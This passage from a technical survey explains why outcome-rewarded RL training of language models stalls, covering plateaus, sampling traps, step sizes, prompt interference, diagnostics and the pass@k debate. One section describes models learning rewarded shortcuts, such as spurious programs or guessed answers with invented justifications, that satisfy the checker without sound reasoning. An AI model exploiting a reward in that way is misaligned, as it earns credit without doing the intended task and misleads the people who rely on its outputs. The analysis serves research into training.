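A strong KL penalty is an exception, because it can make a mostly wrong policy optimal. The policy that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence multiplies the starting model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about $7 \times 10^{10}$, so a correct answer that starts with a probability of one in a million becomes almost certain. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is only about 22,000, and the optimal policy would be right only about 2% of the time.

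### What convergence theory guarantees

The two-answer example is a special case of a broader result. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove that softmax policy gradient always converges to the best policy for tabular policies, which have a separate score for every action in every situation. The result requires exact gradients and a small enough learning rate, and the proof gives no rate of convergence. They also warn that gradients can become vanishingly small at policies that are nearly deterministic but not optimal, and add a penalty that grows as any action's probability approaches zero. With this penalty, they bound the number of steps by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

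Mei and colleagues supply the missing rate. For a single prompt with one best answer $a^*$, they prove that

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\| \ge \pi_\theta(a^*)\,(J^* - J)$$

where $J^*$ is the best possible expected reward. The right-hand side is positive unless the policy is already optimal, so no other policy with finite scores is a stationary point. In the tabular setting, this rules out a spurious local optimum. The inequality also gives a rate. After $t$ steps at a learning rate of 2/5, the shortfall $J^* - J$ is at most $5/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best answer has at any point during training.

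The constant $c$ makes this guarantee weak when the best answer starts with a low probability. If that probability is one in a million, then $c = 10^{-6}$ in the two-answer example, and the bound drops below 0.5 only after ten trillion steps. The exact calculation gives about 1.25 million steps, which is far fewer than the bound suggests but still a large number.

Problems with many successive decisions can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. The policy starts out uniform and the algorithm receives exact gradients, so neither a bad start nor sampling noise is to blame. Even so, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least of the order of

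$$\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{\,c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of situations, $c_2$ is a constant, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The delay grows along the chain because the number of steps each key situation takes is at least roughly the number for the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one takes 1,000 steps, those two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

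Writing an answer is also a chain of decisions with a reward at the end, so the result is a reason for concern about language models. But it is a worst case, because Li and colleagues designed the chain to be hard. A language model also starts from pretraining instead of a uniform policy, and its answers share parameters, unlike those of a tabular policy. Because of this sharing, neither the guarantee of eventual success nor the absence of local optima carries over to language models.

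### When sampling commits the model to a bad answer

In practice, training estimates gradients from samples, so a model can get stuck in a way that it could not with exact gradients. An update can raise the probability of whatever answer the model happened to sample. The model then samples that answer more often, and better answers can become too rare to correct the mistake.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, show that training can settle on the worse of two actions, even when one always earns 1 and the other always earns 0. They use natural policy gradient, which in this setting divides the update for a sampled action by that action's probability. They set the baseline at −1, so the worthless action has an advantage of $0-(-1) = +1$, and choosing it makes it more likely. They ran 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three learning rates. From the smallest learning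 rate to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs ended on the worthless action. They also prove that the policy has a nonzero probability of choosing the worthless action forever.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any number of actions and compares three algorithms.

| Algorithm | With exact gradients | With sampled gradients |
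|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax policy gradient | Reaches the optimum, with an error proportional to $1/t$ | Reaches the optimum in probability |
| Natural policy gradient | Reaches the optimum exponentially fast | Can settle on any action |
| Policy gradient divided by its own length | Reaches the optimum exponentially fast | Can settle on any action |

Only the two faster algorithms can fail. Mei and colleagues prove that some such trade-off is unavoidable for an algorithm that learns only from its own samples and has no outside information about which actions are best. Either it reaches the optimum with certainty but its error shrinks no faster than $1/t$, or it is faster but sometimes fails. They use this to explain why practical methods are sensitive to random initialization, and they propose training several copies. The result is relevant to PPO because researchers often interpret PPO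 as an approximation of natural policy gradient.

Rewarding right answers with 1 and wrong answers with 0 removes the simplest version of this trap. A baseline of −1 is artificial, and Chung and colleagues note that any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 moves their two-action policy toward the right action, whichever action it samples. GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, which is never below 0, so a wrong answer never has a positive advantage. The 2021 theorems assume that every action earns a positive reward, which isn't true when wrong answers earn 0. Under GRPO, sampling can therefore raise a wrong answer's probability only indirectly, as when lowering Sydney's score makes Melbourne more likely.

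An answer or method that earns some reward is more dangerous. Chung and colleagues tested three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. Natural policy gradient sometimes settled on the action worth 0.7, even with the baseline that minimizes the variance of the updates. That baseline can be lower than 0.7, and sampling the second-best action then reinforces it. A higher baseline made the updates noisier but led every run to the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that sampled natural policy gradient converges to the optimum when the baseline is the policy's average reward. The variance is still unbounded with this baseline, but each update commits the policy less strongly to the action it has just sampled. GRPO's group average estimates this baseline, though only roughly with eight rollouts.

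Sampling can also narrow the range of correct answers a model gives. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Plyusov and colleagues that correct answers GRPO doesn't sample can lose probability even while the total probability of correct answers grows. This does no harm when the answers are equally good, but it matters if the lost answer uses a method the model would need on a harder problem.

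### Steps that are too large

A model can also end up on the plateau because training drives it there. Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR*, analyze right-or-wrong rewards on a single prompt. They call $g_1 - g_0$, the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, the Gradient Gap. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the component of this gap along the direction in which the training algorithm actually moves. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the log-odds of a correct answer by

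$$\Delta \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \Delta\mu\,\eta + \text{an error of at most } (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2$$

where $G$ is the largest possible gradient of an answer's log-probability and $L$ measures how quickly that gradient changes. If $\eta$ is at most $\Delta\mu / (2(L + 8G^2))$, the gain outweighs the error and the success probability rises. If the gains also keep adding up without limit, it goes to 1. For much larger steps, Suk and Duan construct a problem in which every step points in a helpful direction and $p$ nevertheless falls at every step, all the way to 0.

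A step that favors the correct answer on average can still make it less likely if the step is too large. Suppose a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the weight of the correct answer by $e^{0.1\eta}$, the weight of half the wrong answers by $e^{\eta}$, and the weight of the other half by $e^{-\eta}$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the odds of being correct rise by 0.5%. With $\eta = 1$, they fall by 28%, because the total weight of the wrong answers grows by a larger factor than the weight of the correct answer. Suk and Duan expect real models to be vulnerable to this because there are usually many different wrong answers and only a few kinds of correct one. Longer answers allow larger gradients and so require smaller steps. They tested these predictions only in simulations of simple choice problems, not on language models.

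Their analysis also clarifies why the plateau is hard to leave. They measure the step after removing the factor $p(1-p)$ from the gradient. With a suitable fixed step size and a steady gap, the number of steps then grows only with $\ln(1/p_0)$, much as it does for supervised fine-tuning. So if the right direction were known, longer steps would easily correct for a small gradient. But the algorithm can find the direction only by comparing correct answers with wrong ones, and when one answer in a million is correct, it needs about a million rollouts to see one. Suk and Duan's second result shows the danger of taking longer steps in a badly estimated direction.

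### Shortcuts that earn the reward

On the plateau, nothing pulls the model toward its wrong answer, but training does pull it toward a wrong method that earns reward. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017), in *From Language to Programs*, ran into this problem when training a network to translate instructions into short programs. One instruction says that the man in the yellow hat moves to the left of the woman in blue. The correct program finds the man by his hat and the woman by her shirt. A spurious program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to produce the right final scene. The reward depends only on the scene, so both programs earn 1. They found at least 1,600 reward-earning programs for the average example, and almost none of them expressed what the instruction meant.

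Even an exact gradient favors the spurious programs, because it weights each successful program by its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of their combined weight. Such ratios arise easily because, when every token is equally likely, a short program is far more likely than a long one, regardless of what the programs mean.

The correct program may never become as likely as the spurious one. On a single example where each program has its own score $z$, the gradient with respect to a rewarded program's score is $\pi(1-p)$, where $\pi$ is that program's probability and $p$ is the total probability of all rewarded programs. This makes $e^{-z}$ fall at the same speed for every rewarded program. If the correct program's score starts at 0 and the spurious program starts 100 times as likely, $e^{-z}$ starts at 1 for the correct program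 and 0.01 for the spurious one. The spurious program's value can't fall below zero, so neither value can fall by more than 0.01, and the correct program's value stays above 0.99. However long training lasts, the correct program's score therefore rises by only about 0.01, while the spurious program's score rises without limit. The correct program's share of the rewarded probability falls from about 1% to nearly zero.

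Training on other examples can correct a confidently wrong model. Guu and colleagues point out that a correct reading of "yellow hat" works in every instruction that mentions one, whereas the spurious programs differ from one example to the next, so their effects may cancel. This was not always enough in their experiments. On one training example, a model trained with one of the methods gave 88.7% of its probability to a program that identified people by position. At test time, the same model referred to people only by position, never by shirt or hat color.

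They changed the update to weight all successful programs in an example more equally. Making the weights completely equal raised accuracy on sequences of five instructions from 33.5% to 42.4% in the hardest of their three domains, but lowered it from 34.3% to 23.5% in another. Rescaling the total weight of the successful programs in each example to 1 made a larger difference. Accuracy was below 1% in all three domains when that total was left proportional to the programs' probability, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and between 33.5% and 48.3% with rescaling. The rescaling is equivalent to maximizing $\log p$ instead of $p$, the same change that shortens the escape time in the two-answer example.

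*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) examines what happens when several policies tie for the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model that reasons its way to the answer gets the same reward as one that guesses it and then invents a justification, so both policies are optimal. Suppose the developers' intended reward also counts something the training reward omits, such as sound reasoning. Xu proves that a policy can then be optimal for the training reward but strictly suboptimal under the intended one, if it fails to choose an equally rewarded action that would do better on the omitted part. An arbitrarily small change in the reward can also decide between tied policies, so behavior may change abruptly. Xu's results do not predict which of the tied policies training will find, but Guu and colleagues' weighting gives a reason to expect the one that was more likely at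 the start.

A shortcut that always earns the reward is at a global optimum of the training objective, so further optimization will not remove it. A shortcut that works only most of the time leaves a gradient toward the sound method, though it may be weak. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The action worth 0.9 could stand for a shortcut that succeeds on nine problems out of ten. If the starting probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, exact policy gradient soon finds the best action. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action at first gains probability about eight times as fast as the best. As the second-best action comes to dominate, the average reward approaches 0.9 and the best action's advantage shrinks to about 0.1.

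### How progress on one prompt can harm another

So far each prompt has been on its own. In a network, an update for one prompt changes the answers to others, sometimes for the worse. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study this in a model with two prompts and two possible answers. The first answer is right for the first prompt, and the second answer for the second. Each prompt has a parameter of its own, and they share a third that favors one answer over the other. Making one prompt's right answer more likely therefore pushes the other prompt the wrong way. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two success probabilities, then

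$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = J_1(1-J_1)\,\big[\,2J_1(1-J_1) - J_2(1-J_2)\,\big]$$

and the same holds for $J_2$ with the roles reversed. When $J_2(1-J_2)$ is more than twice $J_1(1-J_1)$, the first prompt gets worse. For example, if the model starts at 5% on the first prompt and 50% on the second, then by the time the second has reached about 96%, the first has fallen to about 2%. Only then does it begin to recover, from a flatter part of the plateau than where it started.

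Schaul and colleagues call such regions winner-take-all. They prove that policies that fully solve one prompt and score zero on the other are saddle points, from which some directions still lead upward, so they are not local optima either. Supervised learning on the same model has the same conflict between prompts but no plateaus, because its training signal stays strong on the prompt the model has learned less well. In experiments with up to eight prompts, the model tended to learn them one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before. However, these models are tiny, and the researchers note that plateaus are far from universal in larger reinforcement-learning systems.

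Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for the same effect in language models. To a first approximation, an update on answer $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of answer $y'$ to prompt $x'$ by

$$\eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\top\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, reinforcing one correct answer makes the other less likely. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a similar comparison, between the gradients of the success probabilities on two prompts, to define the effect.

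Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They collected answers from each starting model and found that the model became less likely to repeat the correct ones as training went on. Meanwhile, pass@1 on four benchmarks rose while pass@256 fell, dropping below the starting model's level after about 300 steps. Pass@128 also fell more between checkpoints where interference was stronger. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that interference caused the fall. A model may become less likely to repeat an old solution because it now solves the same problem in different words.

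*ReSI-Math* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which a model was trained on one problem at a time with 16 rollouts per update. In one stage, success on the target problem rose from 11 of 16 rollouts to all 16, while success on a related family of problems fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64. Average test accuracy dropped from 80.2% to 78.5%. Ordinary training mixes many problems in each batch, and practice on those the model has already learned would probably limit the damage. A problem the model always fails gets no such protection, because its own rollouts contribute no reward gradient to counteract the effects of training on other problems.

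Transfer between prompts often helps, too. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites work in which models improve on problems they already partly solve, and the improvement carries over to slightly harder ones. Progress on some problems can help or hurt a model's performance on an unsolved one, depending on how their gradients align, and so far researchers have measured this in only a few models.

### Three kinds of trap

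The phrase "spurious local optimum" can therefore refer to at least three conditions that need different remedies. Interference can push an unsolved prompt further down the plateau, but it is not a separate condition.

| Trap | Reward the model earns | What keeps it there | Is it a local optimum? | What would free it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Almost none | Correct answers are too rare to sample, and the expected gradient shrinks with $p$ | No, the slope is upward but tiny | A source of correct answers or a signal that does not depend on them |
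| Sampling-driven commitment | Some, but less than the best answer would | Early samples reinforce a mediocre answer until better ones are rare | Not under exact gradients in the tabular case, though sampled updates can settle there | Less aggressive updates, or sampling that keeps trying other answers |
| Rewarded shortcut | Full or nearly full | The checker gives the shortcut and the sound method the same mark | Yes, if the shortcut always earns full reward | A reward that tells the two apart |

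## How often do training runs lose their signal, and how can one tell?

In published training runs, about a third to nearly all groups of rollouts give no reward signal because every rollout in the group gets the same reward. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) counted the all-fail groups separately. They used GRPO to train two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models on 40,000 mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. Averaged over the run, every rollout was wrong on 33.6% of problems for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 24.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

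Other researchers have made similar counts, mostly to motivate methods that waste fewer rollouts, so they had some reason to show wasteful runs. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) track the share of uniform groups in each batch, and *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a count over 16,882 training steps. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) and *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) separate all-correct groups from all-fail ones. Several of these runs used MATH, a set of competition problems.

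| Source | Model and problems | Stage | All wrong | All correct | Uniform in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, groups of 16 | Average over run | 33.6% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, groups of 16 | Average over run | 24.4% | – | – |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH, groups of 8 | Step 250 | about 5% | about 75% | about 80% |
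| *EP-GRPO* | MATH, groups of 8 | Early, middle, late | – | – | 53.6%, 61.0%, 61.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Late | – | – | about 80% |
| Le and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH, Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k | Range over run | – | – | 30% to 99% |
| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* | Qwen3-0.6B, difficulty levels 3 to 5 | Whole run | 35.9% | 14.1% | 50.0% |

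These shares are not directly comparable, because they depend on the group size as well as the model and the problems. The number of rollouts needed to fill a batch with mixed groups is easier to compare. If 80% of groups are uniform, a trainer has to generate about five times as many rollouts as the batch holds.

### What the correlation of −0.86 can show

Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether all-fail groups go together with poor performance. They compared a naive version of GRPO with a stronger one at a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Across these checkpoints, the share of problems on which every rollout failed had a correlation of −0.86 with the version's relative score, which is its test score divided by the better of the two versions' scores at that step.

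Dividing by the better score was sensible because test scores usually rise during training while all-fail groups become rarer, which alone could produce a strong correlation. But whichever version is ahead always has a relative score of 1, so the correlation may mostly reflect that the stronger version also had fewer all-fail groups. Any other difference between the versions could have caused both its higher score and its rarer all-fail groups. A better model also solves more problems, so good performance may cause fewer all-fail groups rather than result from them. Neighboring checkpoints of one run are nearly the same model, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

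A better test is to reduce the share of all-fail groups on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues' method, AERO, does. When every rollout on a problem fails, AERO draws two more at a time until one succeeds or the budget runs out. The average share of all-fail groups fell from 33.6% to 26.1% on the smaller model and from 24.4% to 17.8% on the larger. Test accuracy rose only from 34.0% to 34.5% on the smaller model, which could easily be chance, and from 46.9% to 48.0% on the larger. AERO also discards many wrong rollouts and changes the baseline, so these gains may have other causes.

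### How the useful band shrinks

According to Le and colleagues, uniform groups are most common at the start of training, when the model often fails every attempt, and near the end, when it solves many problems every time. In Xu and colleagues' run, the share of all-correct groups rose from almost zero to over 50% in the first 50 steps and then settled around 75%. Only about 3,000 of the 12,000 training problems still had any failed attempts. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, also shows a steady rise in problems that the model always solves.

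*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls the problems between easy and hard the learnable band. The model often finds correct answers to easy problems, so it learns them quickly and their groups become all correct. On a hard problem, it may draw hundreds of rollouts before it finds one correct answer to reinforce.

The band therefore shrinks from the top as the model improves, but the evidence that it also shrinks from the bottom is weaker. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) reports a GRPO run in which the share of problems without a correct rollout stayed at around 30%. This suggests that hard problems were not entering the band fast enough to replace the ones the model had mastered. Hard problems could also drop out of the band if training makes rare correct answers rarer, and the fall in pass@256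 that Nguyen and colleagues measured suggests that it does.

Choosing harder problems mostly replaces all-correct groups with all-fail groups. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* reports that when problems were chosen for a predicted success rate of 25%, all-correct groups fell from 14.1% to 6.8%, but all-fail groups rose from 35.9% to 41.5%. The share of mixed groups rose by only 1.7 percentage points.

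Problems move in and out of the band. Zheng and colleagues found that over 90% of the problems with uniform groups in one pass through the data had already had one in an earlier pass. Late in training, a problem has had many chances to produce a uniform group, so this high figure doesn't necessarily mean that problems stay uniform. They also found that about 20% of problems with an earlier uniform group gave mixed groups again, so permanently deleting such problems would throw away useful ones.

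### Why a flat reward curve is ambiguous

If the average reward stays at 0.6 for a thousand steps, the model may be solving the same 60% of problems every time and never solving the rest. No group is then mixed, so the reward provides no signal. Or the model may be solving every problem 60% of the time. In that case, 98% of groups of eight are mixed, and something else is preventing progress. The shares of all-fail and all-correct groups distinguish the two cases, even though the reward curve is the same in both.

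| All-fail groups | All-correct groups | Likely explanation for a flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | The model has learned nearly all the problems |
| Many | Few | The model has hardly begun to learn, or the checker rejects correct answers |
| Many | Many | The model has learned the easy problems and is stuck on the hard ones |
| Few | Few | The groups do carry a signal, so the cause may be noise, a poor step size or interference between problems |

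Researchers who don't record these shares can only guess whether a run has lost its signal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a GRPO run on 30 prompts showed no learning, while a run on 1,000 prompts did. The proposed explanation is that the model soon answered most of the 30 correctly every time, since each came up about 80 times during training. This is plausible, but the researchers did not report how many groups were uniform.

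Filtering can hide the loss of signal. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing groups with identical rewards while keeping the batch size constant, so every batch contained only groups with differing rewards. In such a run, the loss shows up in the number of discarded groups.

A model can also improve slowly on a problem even when its groups are often mixed. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 1,023 MATH problems and followed a set of hard ones that earlier researchers had called unlearnable. The average reward on these rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 on problems labeled learnable. Of 156 problems they examined, 35 gave a usable update at least as often as the average learnable problem, yet the model still improved slowly on them. More mixed groups would probably not have been enough to speed up learning on those 35.

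### Measuring the starting model

The most direct check before training is to sample the starting model many times on each problem and estimate $p$, or equivalently pass@k. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) did this, removed the problems that the model always solved, and measured pass rates again with the best checkpoint when progress stalled. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) selected 53,000 of 200,000 candidate problems and treated a pass rate of zero as a sign that the model could not solve the problem.

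A few failures do not show that a model cannot solve a problem. Chakma and colleagues identified 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one of five training runs. When they later drew 128 answers to each, 116 of the 218 had at least one correct answer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises the same concern about methods that use a small first sample to decide how many more rollouts to give a problem, because on a hard problem that sample almost always contains no successes.

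Chakma and colleagues also estimated how many rollouts it takes to label problems reliably. They called a problem hard if its success rate was at most 10%, and compared the sets of hard problems from two separate measurements of the same model. With 8 rollouts per problem, about 63% of the problems in either set were in both. This overlap rose to 73% with 16 rollouts and 80% with about 40, and they projected that reaching 90% would take 242. These numbers depend on the model and on how many problems have success rates near 10%.

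A pass rate of zero can also mean that the problem is broken. In *LongZero* (2026), models wrote their own questions about long documents. The questions they always failed were often defective, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing. Only 13.1% of the questions from Qwen3-8B received both right and wrong answers before training. If the average reward is zero from the start, Verma recommends checking the spread of rewards within groups, the program that extracts the final answer, and any reward for formatting.

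### Measurements during training

The share of mixed groups is the most useful number to log, ideally alongside the all-fail and all-correct shares. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) calls the mixed share the effective prompt ratio and warns that past pass rates become outdated as the model changes. Bay and Yearick suggest using the formula for uniform groups as a diagnostic, but this requires an estimate of $p$ for each problem, because using the average $p$ underestimates the share of uniform groups.

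It also helps to record how many rollouts the model needed to solve each problem for the first time. For a fixed model that solves a problem with probability $p$, the average is $1/p$. If correct answers become more frequent after the first, the model is learning the problem, whether from its successes on that problem or from training on others. If the model stops solving new problems while many remain unsolved, those problems are probably out of reach at the current sampling rate.

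Entropy is harder to interpret. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which under GRPO come only from mixed groups. Falling entropy therefore suggests that some groups still provide a learning signal, but the model's answers can still be wrong. When Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its confidence approached 100% on both right and wrong answers. High entropy in an all-fail group means the model is already trying varied answers.

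Response length matters mainly because a rollout that reaches the token limit before giving an answer usually receives zero reward, however good its reasoning. If many failed rollouts end at the limit, raising it may restore the signal. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the share of answers cut off fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two measurements at the same limit. Average length can also fall in runs that are improving, so a fall is not a warning sign by itself.

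### How many failures show that $p$ is effectively zero?

Suppose every rollout on a problem has failed. The success probability might be 0.002, in which case more rollouts will find a correct answer fairly soon, or it might be so low that no affordable number will. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which the chance of $n$ failures in a row, $(1-p)^n$, equals 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

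The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$.

| Failures in a row | Upper limit on $p$ | Chance of this many failures if $p = 0.002$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 98.4% |
| 64 | 0.046 | 88.0% |
| 128 | 0.023 | 77.4% |
| 500 | 0.0060 | 36.8% |
| 1,500 | 0.0020 | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 2 in a billion |

Eight failed rollouts in a group are thus compatible with a model that solves the problem 31% of the time. To tell $p = 0.002$ from something much lower, one can sample until the first success or until 1,500 rollouts have failed. If $p$ is 0.002, the first success comes within 347 rollouts half the time, and within 1,500 about 95% of the time.

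A success shows that more samples can help, but it doesn't measure $p$ precisely, since one correct answer in 1,500 is compatible with any $p$ from about 0.00002 to 0.004. The model may also have guessed, so the answer is worth reading. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts on average.

The bound assumes that all $n$ rollouts come from the same unchanged model, with the temperature and length limit used in training. Failures collected over a long run don't qualify, because the model changes between them. Zhou and colleagues warn that rollouts in a group tend to fail in similar ways, which would make successes rarer than the formula predicts. But when rollouts are drawn independently from one model on one problem, a low $p$ already accounts for that similarity, and the bound still holds. It would fail if the rollouts shared a randomly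 chosen opening. The 95% also applies to each problem separately. Among 1,000 problems with $p = 0.002$, about 50 would produce 1,500 failures in a row.

No number of failures proves that $p$ is exactly zero. Whether it is effectively zero depends on how many rollouts the run will sample. If the run samples the problem ten times with eight rollouts each time, and $p = 0.002$, the chance of getting even one correct answer is only 15%. With 64 rollouts each time, the chance is 72%.

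## Can outcome-only training reach answers the starting model almost never gives?

If $p$ is one in a million, a run that samples a problem a few hundred times will probably never produce a correct answer. Researchers disagree about whether training can teach a model to give such answers. Some hold that RLVR only increases the frequency of answers the starting model could already give. Others report that trained models solve problems the starting model could not, especially after long training or on tasks where the starting model is weak.

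Both sides mostly rely on pass@k with a large $k$. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains how to interpret it. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k at or below the starting model's level, it has mainly shifted probability among answers the starting model could already produce. If the trained model solves problems that the starting model failed with the same number of attempts, training has extended what the model can solve.

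### The evidence for sharpening

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the starting models matched them at tens or hundreds of attempts and solved more beyond that. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

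They also followed one GRPO run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

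Pass@256 fell even on the training problems. With 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, each problem got about 230 rollouts over the run. If the starting model had failed a problem 256 times, those rollouts would often have included no correct answer to learn from.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. In a sample of 51 programming problems, a different trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The starting model had failed only one of the 20 problems that the trained model solved.

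Changing the training method made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, reached a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-out problems, close to the starting model's 69.1%. Using 32 rollouts per problem instead of 8 helped slightly at large $k$, but the starting model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. This did not close the gap, so lost variety is only part of the explanation. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every $k$.

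### Gains and losses problem by problem

The best-known claim on the other side comes from ProRL (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and concluded that this expands what a model can solve. They used GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference model in the KL penalty. Four of the eight researchers later worked on a study that tested ProRL and reached a less favorable conclusion.

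*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) checked which individual problems each model solved before and after training. An average score can hide these changes, because a model that gains ten problems and loses ten others keeps the same score. The study drew up to 8,192 answers per problem in mathematics and up to 2,048 in other subjects, except for OLMo, from which it drew 256.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Only by the trained model | Only by the starting model | By neither |
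|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

ProRL solved 48 (about 6%) of the problems its starting model had failed, but failed 175 (about 7%) of those the starting model had solved. Some of these changes are due to luck, because a model with a very low $p$ may find a correct answer in one set of samples and miss it in the next. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it cannot explain the difference.

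The results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, are more favorable to ProRL.

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest $k$ | Starting model, largest $k$ | ProRL, largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring graphs with 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
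| Counting animals' legs | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Evaluating power functions | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

The most striking result is on graph-coloring problems, 41% of which the starting model solved when given 1,024 attempts at each. If its chance of success per attempt, $p$, were 0.001 on every problem, it would have solved about 64%, so $p$ was probably below 0.001 on at least a third of the problems. After training, the model solved 88% on its first attempt. RLVR can therefore make a model usually give answers that it almost never gave before, at least when the training data include related puzzles, as ProRL's did.

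Wu and colleagues tried to separate these gains from improvements in formatting. The starting model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation, so they clarified the prompts and made the checker more lenient. They suspect that some of the remaining gains still come from better formatting.

### What a pass@k comparison can settle

A pass@k comparison cannot show that the starting model would never give an answer, since even 8,192 failures are compatible with a success probability $p$ of 0.00037 per attempt. An answer can therefore be called new only relative to a given number of attempts, so the dispute is partly about definitions. If a model goes from one success in 3,000 attempts to nine in ten, one researcher may call it sharpening and another a new ability.

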